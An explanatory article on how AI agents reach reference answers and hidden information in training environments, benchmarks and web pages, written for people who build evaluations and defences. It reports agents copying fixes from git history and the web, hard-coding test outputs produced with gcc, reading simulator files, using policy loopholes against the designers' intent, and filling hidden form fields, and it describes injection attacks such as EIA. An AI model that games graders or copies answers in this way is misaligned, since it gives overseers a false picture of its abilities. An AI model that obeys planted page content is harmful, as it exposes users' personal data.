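An agent that overlooked empty strings now knows what the function should return for them. It has been given part of the specification that it should have worked out from the problem description, even though it hasn't seen the developers' solution.

Test statuses reveal information even without the test names. With *n* hidden tests, a verdict of right or wrong conveys at most one bit per submission. The number of tests passed conveys at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits, and the full list of statuses at most *n*. For 20 tests, these limits are 1, 4.4 and 20 bits. Real tests tend to fail together, so the actual amounts are lower, but an agent that changes one thing at a time can still see which tests change status.

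Some of this information arguably belongs in the task. Hidden tests sometimes call a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix under another name fails. To avoid this, Badertdinov and colleagues generate a description of the functions and classes that each task's tests use. Including that description in the task gives every agent the same information at the start. An agent sees the leaked list only after a submission fails, which makes a quick failed submission worthwhile.

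### Auditing 147 training environments

Zarov and colleagues found this leak while training Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter language model whose copies work in teams of up to nine. They trained it in 147 environments, and their account of the faults they found is one of the more detailed public records of how often reference answers reach a model during training.

The team audited the environments throughout training. Every one to three days, it took between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions and produced a record of each one, with every tool result (its text, reward and metadata), every error and the reason the session ended. It then ran four kinds of checks on these records:

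| Check | What it looks for | What a hit can show |
|---|---|---|
| Run-wide invariants | Sessions that end more than once, results accepted after the end, infinite or undefined rewards | A fault in the software |
| Health rates | Sessions lost to crashes in the environment or infrastructure | A fault in the software |
| Signatures | Text in feedback that resembles a reference answer; attempts to read the grader's files, later versions of the code or code-hosting sites | Exposure in the first case, attempted use in the others |
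| Score modes and top sessions | Many sessions with exactly the same score; the three best sessions in each environment | A shortcut that earned reward |

For the top sessions, the researchers reconstructed the submitted work from the agent's edits and checked what that work did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything, then merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

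Leaked references were the most widespread problem. In 60 of the 147 environments (41%), the model received some form of the reference, such as the correct answer, the scoring rubric or the names of hidden tests. The most common causes were feedback text, tool results converted to text together with their metadata, and exception messages meant to help agents retry.

The 60 environments are those for which someone merged a fix for a leak, whether or not an agent had ever acted on it. Some of the leaks may have appeared only in a rare error message, and Zarov and colleagues don't report how many of the 60 environments their agents exploited. The count could also be too low, because a search for text that resembles a reference will miss references in an unexpected form. The leaks may not be 60 independent mistakes, since some of the team's fixes were to OpenReward's shared software, where a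 single careless conversion could affect many environments.

There is much better evidence that agents exploited some other faults. In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into a form the computer can run. The sandbox (the isolated system in which the agents worked) also contained gcc, an existing C compiler, because the new compiler needed parts of it for the last steps of the translation. No file in the sandbox contained the answers, but one agent generated them by running the inherited gcc on the available test programs. It stored the outputs in a table inside its own compiler and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

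Zarov and colleagues add that they found many kinds of fault in the agents' sessions before they found them in the code. This would be expected if leaks arise where components meet. A tool that stores an answer in metadata and a harness that prints metadata can each look fine to a reviewer, even though together they leak the answer.

### Fixes in a repository's history

Programming tasks have a further source of answers. Most projects keep their code in git, a program that records every saved version, or commit, together with its predecessor. Copying a repository normally copies this entire history. To create a task from an old bug, a developer copies the repository and sets the files back to the version before the fix:

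```
1 --- 2 --- 3 --- 4 --- 5    main branch
      |           |
      |           the developers' fix
      the task starts here
```

The files now match version 2, but the copy still contains versions 3 to 5. The command `git log --all` lists them, and `git show` followed by the number of version 4 prints the developers' fix. The usual command for going back, `git reset --hard`, changes the files and the current position in the history but doesn't delete the later versions. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* points out that the benchmark's original agent setup ran this command and then did nothing to remove them.

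Zarov and colleagues found several variants of the problem. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, two other collections of programming tasks, came with the full history, including the later fix. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from the MiMo collection (19%), the finished implementation was still on the main branch. SWE-smith, which creates tasks by putting bugs into working code, left each bug as an uncommitted change, so `git diff` showed the bug and one more command removed it.

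The team counted 14 environments in which agents could recover the solution from their surroundings or, in some cases, alter files the grader relied on, so not all 14 leaked an answer.

These figures again describe exposure, but there is also evidence that agents use repository history. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model from the Chinese company IQuestLab, had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a widely used set of such tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the benchmark-auditing tool BenchJack, reports that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log` and copying the fix.

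A quarter of 81.4% is about 20 percentage points, but the score without copying could have been higher than 61%, because the model might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Clauday's *IQuest-Coder-V1* lists a score of 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, and does not explain the difference. If the lower score comes from running the same tasks without the later history, the model could solve on its own most of the tasks whose answers it had copied. Clauday also mentions that IQuestLab trained the model on commit histories, so consulting the log may have been part of how it normally worked.

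In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor carried out a larger audit, which Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro without being told which had succeeded. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and had searched the repository's history for it in 9%.

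Cursor then removed the history and restricted internet access, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the audited attempts are typical of those behind the first score, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, yet the score fell by only 14. The agent could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had retrieved. Copying was therefore much more common than the drop in the score suggests, but it inflated the score much less than the share of copied answers suggests.

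Leftover files can also prompt an agent to look for an existing solution, even when the files don't contain one. Jain describes a task involving a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the system's installed copy of jq, which was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and became more inclined to search for the solution than to write one.

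SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future commit history from the benchmark's system images, the ready-made environments in which the agent works. Cursor's images were older and still contained it. Any team still using images downloaded before the fix has the same leak.

### Scene files and success checks for simulated robots

Robot simulators expose a different kind of hidden state. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the BenchJack team) studied language-model agents that write control programs for robot arms. An agent has an hour or two per task to write a program, test it in a simulator and revise it based on what went wrong. The researchers then freeze the program, and a separate judge runs it from ten starting positions the agent has never seen.

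The judge was meant to withhold everything a real robot wouldn't know. It kept the test positions and its own copy of the grading code out of the agent's reach, and it ignored any success that the program reported for itself. But the agent also needed a working simulator for practice, and a simulator needs files that describe the shape of every object. The agents read them:

| Model | Tasks | Runs in which it read object or scene files | Share |
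|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | LIBERO (household tasks) | 115 of 179 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | LIBERO-PRO (altered versions of those tasks) | 552 of 1,015 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | RoboLab (cluttered scenes, a different simulator) | 1,533 of 1,743 | 88% |
| Kimi-k3 | All except RoboLab | 284 of 1,260 | 23% |

These are counts of use, unlike the 60 leaking environments in the Avalon-M1 audit. They don't show how much the files contributed to the scores. Wang and colleagues say reading the files helped, but don't report scores for agents without them.

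The programs could also call the simulator's success check, which reports whether the task is complete. The researchers left it available as a signal to stop. Of the RoboLab programs that the judge graded, 47% of GPT-5.6-sol's and 5% of Opus's used the check's result to stop or to choose what to do next.

A yes-or-no answer about whether a try succeeded can be valuable to a robot. Suppose a robot has to put a banana in a bowl, each grasp succeeds 40% of the time, and there is time for three independent tries. A program that checks this answer after each try and stops at the first success will succeed 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the time. Without the answer, the program has to judge from its cameras whether the banana is in the bowl, so it may stop too early, or try again and knock the banana out.

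Another SEAR experiment suggests how hard that judgment is. In some runs, the agents practiced without a judge and had to detect success themselves. One Opus agent built a detector from only 16 practice attempts. The detector reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them, and 637 attempts ended without another try at the grasp. The run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without that detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

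GPT-5.6-sol relied on the simulator's success check but still scored lower than Opus on RoboLab. It scored 46.9% when it started each task without saved experience, and Opus scored 61.9%. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the check helped either of them.

Wang and colleagues also found a leak in the judge's feedback. During development, the judge tested programs on a separate set of starting positions and reported the results. For RoboLab, the report described the object layouts, so an agent could rebuild them in its own simulator and practice on them. The final scores came from other layouts, which limited the leak's effect. The researchers found no sign in the logs they inspected that agents had reconstructed the final layouts as well, but they could not rule it out.

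### Instructions in saved memories

SEAR's agents can keep a library of code and written notes from one task to the next. To test whether this experience helps with tasks the agent does not yet know about, the researchers withheld the instructions in some runs. In those runs, the agent explored a scene, invented its own exercises and learned the real task only at the end. The test works only if the instructions stay hidden during exploration.

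LIBERO's task files contain the instruction in three places. For a task in which the robot turns on a stove, the relevant parts look roughly like this:

```
file name:   turn_on_the_stove.bddl
language:    Turn on the stove
goal:        (Turnon flat_stove_1)
```

Deleting the language entry removes the obvious copy of the instruction. The file name still contains it in plain words, and the goal contains it in the notation the simulator uses to check for success. All three have a legitimate use, since people find the task by its file name, models read the language entry, and the simulator evaluates the goal. A designer who wants to hide the instruction has to deal with each of them.

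Even then, the agent may already have the instruction in its notes. In SEAR's ordinary runs, the researchers gave agents the instructions openly, and the agents saved lessons from those tasks. Opus's library at the end of LIBERO included a note quoting one instruction, "Turn on the stove", word for word. A later library, saved after LIBERO-PRO, matched 10 of the 40 LIBERO instructions and 27 of the 160 LIBERO-PRO instructions. Wang and colleagues found this when they checked the libraries they had intended to use for the runs with hidden instructions, and they could not use that one.

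The instruction was not secret when the agent wrote the note. It became privileged information only when the researchers reused the library in an experiment that depended on hiding it. A check of the new environment would have found nothing wrong, because the text came in with the agent.

Notes can also pass on false information. The Opus agent with the faulty success detector saved the detector's result as a fact, and every later session in that run inherited it. SEAR's procedure did not require agents to recheck old notes before relying on them.

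### When permitted use undermines a conclusion

SEAR's agents broke no rule by reading the object files, and a rule against it would have been awkward because the simulator has to load the same files. But as Wang and colleagues note, a physical robot can't look up an object's geometry before it acts. A program that uses the exact width of a mug's handle may succeed in simulation but have no way to get that number in a kitchen.

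Whether this invalidates a result depends on what someone concludes from it. The scores are sound evidence that these agents can solve these simulated tasks when the files are available, but weaker evidence about robots in unfamiliar homes. They may be fully relevant to a factory robot that handles the same parts every day, because the manufacturer has drawings of the parts and an engineer can supply the measurements.

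SEAR mainly tested whether saved experience helps an agent, and access to the scene files weakens that result less. On RoboLab, Opus scored 68.0% with its library and 61.9% without one. It could read the scene files in both conditions, so access to them doesn't explain the difference. Without the files, the benefit might be larger or smaller, because an agent that had to estimate every shape from camera images might gain more from saved grasping routines or might write worse ones.

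The researchers also ran agents on real robot arms, where Opus's frozen programs scored 35.6% on five tasks. This is well below its simulated scores, but the tasks and objects were different and the agent started with an empty library, so the gap doesn't show how much losing the files lowered the score. Measuring that would require running the same simulated tasks with the files out of reach.

In environments where agents forecast or trade, Zarov and colleagues treat any data dated after the agent's first decision as a leak. The rule works because a real forecaster could not have such data, even if the environment provides it openly. It also works well for repository history. Commits from before the bug report are part of a programmer's normal working material and often explain why the code looks the way it does. Later commits would not yet exist for someone fixing the bug at the time. An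 agent may read both with the same permitted command, but only the later ones let it look up the fix, so that the task no longer tests whether it can repair the bug.

Jain also points out that some benchmarks are meant to test how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase, and for those, broad access is part of the task. A sensible programmer who just wanted to repair the software would look up a published fix too. Doing so becomes a problem when people read the score as a measure of how well the agent can solve bugs that nobody has fixed before.

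The rule about dates does not cover answers the model learned in its original training. In one Avalon-M1 environment, agents bet on past cricket matches and won 61.8% of their bets, while well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues regard this as consistent with hindsight, since the model may have read the match results during that training. If so, the environment would not measure forecasting even if it withheld every later file and message.

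## Page markup and general browser actions in web agents

SEAR's agents read measurements that a robot's camera would not have shown them. Web agents that shop, book or fill in forms are often in a similar position, because the code behind a page contains more than the browser displays. Much of the extra content is inherited from the templates, component libraries and older pages that developers build from, since they often hide parts they no longer want instead of deleting them.

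### One form in three views

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) sorts web agents by which view of a page they receive: a screenshot, the document tree (DOM) or the accessibility tree. The DOM is the browser's record of every element on the page, and a harness usually passes it on as HTML. The accessibility tree is a shorter outline that browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive software. It lists the buttons, links and text boxes with their names. Many harnesses combine two of these views.

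Suppose a shop wants a form for questions about deliveries and reuses an old contact form. The new form doesn't need a phone number, but the shop's software rejects any submission without a `phone` field, so the designer makes the phone box transparent:

```html
<form>
  <!-- Copied from the old contact form -->
  <label>Order number <input name="order"></label>
  <label style="opacity: 0">Phone number <input name="phone"></label>
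  <input type="hidden" name="priority" value="low">
  <p aria-hidden="true">We reply within two days.</p>
  <button>Send</button>
</form>
```

A customer sees a box for the order number, an empty space, the sentence about replies and a button. The accessibility tree, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```
textbox 'Order number'
textbox 'Phone number'
button 'Send'
```

| Part of the form | Screenshot | HTML | Accessibility tree |
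|---|---|---|---|
| Order number box and button | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent phone box | No | Yes | Yes |
| `priority` field and its value | No | Yes | No |
| Comment about the old form | No | Yes | No |
| "We reply within two days." | Yes | Yes | No |

The tree leaves out the comment and the `priority` field because no user can operate them. It keeps the phone box because transparency doesn't remove an element from the tree. The last row shows the opposite problem. The tree leaves out any text that the developer has marked `aria-hidden`, even if it is visible on the screen, and *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) lists this among the tree's defects.

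The harness also affects what the agent learns from a given view. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes a rich and a simple version of the accessibility tree. Only the rich one includes attributes such as whether a field is required, which could be what leads an agent to fill in the phone box. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints a sample page in all three views, and both text versions label elements as "visible", so a harness can keep an element and still indicate whether a person would see it.

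### Success rates with each view

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) found in *Read More, Think More* that detailed markup helps stronger models and hurts weaker ones. They ran the same models with different views of each page on 330 tasks from WorkArena, a benchmark of office work such as ordering equipment and filtering lists. The HTML view included layout information from the page's style rules.

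| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | No image input |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | No image input |

The gap persisted when the researchers gave both views the same format, so the text's layout didn't cause it. With HTML, the smallest model in the table more often tried to use elements that did not exist, while GPT-5.1 made fewer failed clicks on elements covered by others. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 read the stacking order from the style rules. If so, it benefited from information that users don't see directly, in a way that nobody would object to.

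The gains came mainly from filtering and sorting lists and from reading charts. On the 50 form-filling tasks, GPT-5.1 completed about six fewer with HTML than with the tree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about four more. The study doesn't establish how often hidden fields contributed to either change. None of its three conditions showed the agent only a screenshot.

Other comparisons test whether the way an agent views a page makes it easier to mislead. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) used prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent will read. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with a screenshot added. With so few successes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

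*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested three agents with and without screenshots on pages with dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they didn't intend. With screenshots, all three completed fewer tasks, and two became more susceptible to the dark patterns while one became less susceptible. *DECEPTICON* (2025) found that dark patterns worked on 68.3% of attempts by an agent that clicks on screen coordinates and 74.7% of attempts by agents that choose from numbered elements, but it compared one agent with an average over several others. There is therefore little evidence that adding screenshots makes an agent harder to manipulate.

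### An invisible checkbox

Those experiments mostly concern content that a person could see. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested invisible content directly. To find out whether survey researchers could detect AI agents posing as human respondents, they hid traps in an online survey and had nine agents complete it 40 times each.

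One trap was a fully transparent checkbox labeled "Please confirm that you have read this." Another was an instruction to name mango as a favorite ice cream flavor, placed in a container too small to display it. The agents' prompt included an instruction to ignore embedded commands.

| Agent | Page views | Ticked the invisible box | Followed the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | HTML only | 50% | 100% |
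| Devstral Small 2 24B | HTML only | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | HTML only | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | HTML only | 80% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HTML only | 95% | 100% |
| GPT Agent | Screenshot and HTML | 3% | 0% |
| Perplexity Comet | Screenshot and HTML | 15% | 0% |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | Screenshot and HTML | 58% | 0% |
| Browser Use | Screenshot and HTML | 100% | 0% |

These are counts of use. The box was not on the screen, so an agent that ticked it must have found it in the page's code. Ticking it was also reasonable for the agent, since surveys often contain such a box and its label didn't look suspicious.

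The agents with screenshots did better on average, but they also used different models and software, so the screenshots may not be the reason. Browser Use had a screenshot and still ticked the box every time, so a screenshot isn't enough by itself. All five HTML-only agents ran in the same browser extension. They never followed two similar instructions that the researchers hid in near-white text and beyond the edge of the page. But those instructions had different wording and appeared on a different page of the survey, so the hiding method may not be why the agents didn't follow them.

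The transparent checkbox was the hardest check for the nine agents to pass. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) had earlier recommended against fully transparent traps, on the grounds that agents' software excludes such elements or fails to detect them. A website's designer can't assume that the agent's harness will filter out what users can't see.

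### Personal details in hidden fields

Ticking an invisible checkbox does little harm, but filling in an invisible text box can give away personal information. If a user asks an agent to submit the delivery form and the agent knows the user's phone number, it has good reason to fill in the transparent phone field. The shop then receives the number, though the user never saw the form ask for it.

An attacker can create such a field on purpose. In *EIA* (Environmental Injection Attack), Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) added a transparent copy of a genuine field to saved pages from real websites. The copy was labeled as the right place to enter information such as the recipient's name. A script sent off whatever the agent typed and then deleted the copy, after which the agent could continue its task.

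The tests covered 177 steps that involved personal details and used SeeAct, an agent that chooses each step in two stages. In the first stage, the model receives only a screenshot and describes what to do next, such as typing the recipient's name. In the second, it also receives the HTML and picks the element to type into. The transparent copy could therefore affect only the second stage.

With GPT-4V as its model, SeeAct typed the correct detail into a false copy of a field in up to 70% of steps when the copy was directly above the genuine field, but in only 4% when the same kind of copy was at the bottom of the page. With two open models, the rates were at most 49% and 16%. The weaker of the two could rarely complete a step correctly even without an attack.

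The screenshot limited what the agent would disclose, and the HTML determined where the disclosure went. When the attackers tried to obtain the user's whole request instead of a single detail, they failed every time, because the agent had already decided what to type in the first stage, based on the clean screenshot. Liao and colleagues then made the text slightly visible, at 20% opacity, and the attack succeeded in up to 16% of steps.

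Three warnings in the system prompt barely changed the results. The web security service VirusTotal flagged none of the altered pages, since the attack relies on ordinary sentences that such tools don't treat as malicious. The tests used models that are now several generations old, and the attackers chose the false field's wording and position, so the results don't indicate how often a current agent would fill in a field that a developer had merely left behind.

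### Newer attacks and defenses

Later work shows that visible fields can also cause leaks. In the *GapLeak* (2026) attack, the attacker controls only a normal, visible form that requests something the user hasn't provided. Web agents tend to continue with a task when they meet an obstacle, so an agent may search for the missing detail in sources that the user never meant it to consult. The attack needs no hidden elements or planted instructions, so a filter for invisible content would not help.

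Information can also leak because the agent reads too much. *PrivWeb* (2025) points out that a page's code can contain sensitive data that the page doesn't display. A user watching the screen can't tell that the agent has this data.

Some defenses look for differences between a page's code and what it displays. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser-based filter that checks how the browser draws each element. The prototype focuses mainly on opacity and font size, so it should catch the transparent phone box, but it doesn't calculate color contrast and could miss near-white text on a white page. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), which studies sites that serve agents different content from people, uses more tests, including contrast, clipping and position. Its researchers also had to search comments, image descriptions, page metadata and several other places that can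 hold text the page doesn't display.

Anthropic reports significant progress in making its Claude browser extension more resistant to prompt injection, measured against an attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. This is encouraging for planted instructions like those in EIA, but it is weaker evidence about a leftover phone number field, which contains no instructions.

### Opening any address

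An agent's actions can also reach further than its task requires. Most web agents have an action that opens an address, like typing one into a browser's address bar. The designer of a new task normally inherits this action with the other browser controls and expects the agent to use it to move around the task's website. But it can open any address that the browser's computer and network allow.

The WebArena benchmark has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites, including a map and the administration pages of an online shop. BenchJack's audit found that the agent's browser could open files on the computer it ran on as well as websites. That computer held a settings file for each task, which included the reference answer. An agent could therefore read the answers to all 812 tasks through ordinary browsing.

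The answers were exposed because the browser ran on the computer that held them, with no restriction on which addresses it could open. If the browser had run on a separate machine, the same action would not have reached the files.

For 335 of the tasks (41%), the grader only compares the agent's written answer with the reference, so an agent that had read the file could simply repeat it. BenchJack's exploit earned full marks on all 812 tasks, but some of the others required more than reading the file. For those, the exploit used a stand-in website that displayed the expected content and a stand-in for the language model that the grader calls for judgments. An agent in a normal test would not control the grader's model. The 812 figure therefore counts exposed answers, and an agent could pass fewer tasks just by looking up the answers.

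An auditing system designed to find exploits produced this one. Wang and colleagues, who created BenchJack, state that they do not show frontier models using such exploits in normal runs, and that some may be hard for a model to construct. There seems to be no public report of an ordinary agent opening WebArena's answer files. An agent would have to suspect the files existed and work out where they were, with no mention of them on the websites or in the list of actions.

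Ordinary agents use open-ended access to find an answer when that is easier than working it out. The agent in Cursor's audit, for example, looked up published fixes on the web. It is therefore plausible that a capable agent would use an exposed answer file it came across, but the audit isn't evidence that any agent has done so on WebArena.

When someone uses an agent in their own browser, private pages are at risk rather than reference answers. Browsers follow the same-origin policy, which generally stops a script on one website from reading data on another. Without breaking any technical rule, an agent can get around this policy by reading a page on one site and typing what it learned into another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) models this problem with imitation websites, where an agent could carry private information from one page into a public reply on X, a Discord message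 or a Google Forms questionnaire.

### How much of the page should an agent see?

The best argument for rich markup is accuracy. GPT-5.1's gain of 17.5 percentage points is too large for a developer to dismiss easily. Markup can also supply information that a screenshot lacks, such as the name of a button that displays only an icon. Liao and colleagues note that an agent that ignored such labels would understand many pages less well. But on form-filling tasks, where a hidden field can do the most damage, HTML helped one of the two strongest models in the WorkArena comparison and hurt the other.

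The accessibility tree is preferable to HTML in one respect because it uses fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). In the same comparison, GPT-5.1 received an average of 6,720 tokens per step with the tree and 56,653 with HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives an example of a single form field that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. Token use is a weaker argument against screenshots, because adding one to the tree raised the average by only about 700 tokens.

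The usefulness of the accessibility tree depends on the labels that developers write. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens of the kind used to train agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, and the figure was 73% among input controls. Some of those elements may have been purely decorative, and a screen reader can sometimes use nearby text instead. Still, filling in the missing labels helps both screen reader users and agent developers.

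That shared interest complicates any plan to remove everything invisible. Developers often hide text meant only for screen readers, using much the same technique that hid the mango instruction in the survey. A filter that deletes all such text would remove helpful labels along with hidden instructions.

Restricting an agent to what a user sees also lets the user check its work by looking at the same screen, and lets researchers compare agents with people more fairly. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on computers and phones, uses only screenshots for its main results. Its stated reasons are that screenshots match human perception and are available everywhere, while some applications don't provide clean structured data. It keeps the accessibility tree as an option for debugging and for experiments that compare it with screenshots.

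But a person's view of a page can also be misleading, so an agent that sees exactly what its user sees can make the same mistakes. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added dark patterns to 55 real shopping and service websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time.

A harness could let the agent read the full markup but refuse to type personal details into a field that the browser isn't currently displaying. Liao and colleagues object to deleting transparent elements because many legitimate ones start out transparent and fade in. Checking at the moment of typing would largely avoid this problem, since a genuine text box normally has to appear before a person can use it. The check would block both the leftover phone box and the fully transparent fields in EIA. The version at 20%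 opacity would pass unless the check also set a minimum visibility, and the form in *GapLeak* would pass either way because its field is visible.

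## Extra tools, parameters and returned data

A designer can compare a web page with what the agent receives from it, but most software tools have no page. The agent calls a function and gets data back. Whoever wrote the function decided what it can change and what it returns, often for an earlier purpose.

### Tool sets written for a whole job

Developers tend to write a set of tools for a job, such as customer support, rather than a single task. Suppose the support desk in the order lookup example has ten tools. The question about a delivery date needs only two, one that reads the order and one that looks up transit times. Giving the agent all ten is still reasonable if its next customer may want a refund.

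An agent that needs two tools but has ten may call one of the other eight by mistake, and the wording of a tool's description affects how likely that is. The extra tools also increase the number of possible call sequences. Ignoring parameters, an agent with two tools can make four different sequences of two calls, while an agent with ten can make 100. A sequence can achieve something that none of its calls would achieve alone, so a designer who reviews the ten tools one at a time can miss what they do in combination.

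### The basic economy ticket

A well-known example comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers over several turns. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes a scenario in which the model works for an airline. A distressed customer wants to fly two days later but has a basic economy ticket, and the airline doesn't allow flight changes on those. The benchmark expects the agent to refuse.

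Claude Opus 4.5 read the policy again and found a separate rule, under which "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It worked out a route in two steps:

| Step | Rule that permits it | Booking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | | Basic economy, original date |
| Upgrade the cabin | Any ticket can change cabin | Economy, original date |
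| Move the flight | Economy tickets can change flights | Economy, two days later |

The grader marked this as a failure. According to Anthropic, it did so because the benchmark's designers had not anticipated the solution.

Each step looks correct on its own. When the agent asks to move the flight, the customer already has an economy booking, so a check of only the current cabin would allow the change. To block the sequence, the airline would have to record which fare the customer originally bought and keep applying that fare's restrictions after an upgrade.

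Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", and there is a good case for that. The policy's rule on cabin changes specifically mentions basic economy, so the airline evidently meant to let those customers upgrade. The customer also pays more, partly for the flexibility that comes with a more expensive ticket. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi considers the behavior aligned unless someone has told the model to follow the spirit of the rules, and would expect a human agent who spotted the option to do the same.

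But Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the same model, a longer document about its abilities and safety, calls the route a loophole and says the policy was designed to prevent the outcome. It also describes two variants. In one, the model upgraded the customer, changed the flight and could then downgrade the customer to a cheaper cabin. In the other, it canceled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. The model's written reasoning often expressed sympathy, such as for a customer who had to travel at another time after a death in the family.

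The variants are harder to defend as good service. A customer who upgrades and stays in economy has bought a different product, but one who returns to basic economy after the change has the same kind of ticket on a new date, which the rule forbids. Canceling and rebooking is harder to judge because it depends on what the customer gets back for the old ticket. If the customer simply pays for a second ticket, the airline has lost nothing that its rule was likely to protect.

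The cabin rule is also ambiguous. "Without changing the flights" could describe a single request, leaving the customer free to make another request afterwards, or it could be a condition on the upgrade, which the second step breaks. thezvi asked several models for their opinion. Claude Opus 4.5 found the decision difficult but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. A benchmark graded by a model might therefore reach a different verdict depending on the model.

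Anthropic acknowledges that clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Here the agent lost the point, so the unforeseen sequence lowered its score instead of raising it. The lower score understates the model's ability to solve a customer's problem, but it may be a fair result for an airline that wants to know whether an agent will stop where the policy's designers intended.

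### Ending the task early

When an agent refuses the airline customer's request, the booking stays unchanged. A grader that checks only the booking will also pass an agent that ends the conversation without reading the request.

Agents need a general way to stop, such as a tool for submitting an answer, handing over to a person or reporting that a task is impossible. OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on desktop computers, lets an agent declare a task infeasible. Designers include this option because some tasks are impossible, but when every task shares the same list of actions, the option is also available in tasks that are possible.

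Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the right response to 30 of them is to refuse. An agent that always refuses scores 30%. An agent that never refuses and completes 40% of the other 70 tasks scores 28%, so it ranks lower even though it is the only one that completes any of those 70.

The same arithmetic affects training. Let *r* be the probability, as far as the agent can tell, that the task in front of it is impossible, and let *s* be its chance of completing the task if it is possible. Suppose the grader gives one point for completing a possible task and one for correctly reporting an impossible one. Giving up at once earns *r* points on average, and trying without giving up later earns (1 − *r*)*s*. Giving up therefore pays better whenever

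*r* > *s* / (1 + *s*)

For an agent that completes a quarter of the possible tasks it tries, the threshold is 20%, so it gets more reward by giving up on a task with a 25% chance of being impossible than by attempting it. Early in training, when *s* is close to zero, giving up gets more reward on almost any task that might be impossible, and an agent that learns to give up misses the practice that would raise *s*. An agent that can investigate before giving up has less reason to give up immediately, provided the grader doesn't penalize the extra steps.

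If a designer removes the option to refuse, an agent that must submit a delivery date for an order with no dispatch date can only invent one. The designer can instead keep the option and report separate scores for possible and impossible tasks. An agent that always refuses would then score 100% on the impossible tasks and zero on the others, so readers wouldn't mistake it for a capable agent.

### Two older API faults

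Extra data and parameters were familiar problems in web software before language models used tools. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a largely volunteer community, included both in its first list of API risks, *The Ten Most Critical API Security Risks* (2019).

OWASP calls the first one excessive data exposure. A developer writes a function that returns every property of an object and relies on the receiving app to show only the appropriate ones. In one of OWASP's examples, a security guard may view only the cameras in certain buildings, and the guard's app displays only those. But the response the app receives lists every camera on the site, each with a token for watching it live, so someone who intercepts the app's traffic can read the whole list.

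`get_order` has this fault, since it returns the complete record, including the staff note and the testers' expected answer. A screen could hide both from support staff, but a language model receives the whole response unless the harness filters it. An agent gets surplus data in the normal reply, even if it never looks for any, whereas an attacker has to intercept traffic to see the surplus camera data.

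OWASP advises developers to avoid generic conversion methods such as `to_json()` and `to_string()` and to choose which properties to return. TRL once used a similar generic conversion, Python's `str(result)`, on every tool response. OWASP also warns that automatic tools usually miss the fault, because telling legitimate data from sensitive data requires a deep understanding of the application. Telling them apart is even harder when one tool serves many tasks. An agent needs the dispatch date to work out when a parcel will arrive, but the date would give away the answer if the agent's task is to infer it from tracking messages.

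The second fault, mass assignment, concerns data the client sends. Many frameworks can copy every property in a request straight into an internal object, so the developer doesn't have to write code for each one. Without a list of permitted properties, a client can set properties it should not control. MITRE, which maintains a catalog of software weaknesses, defines the underlying flaw as a failure to control which attributes an incoming request can modify.

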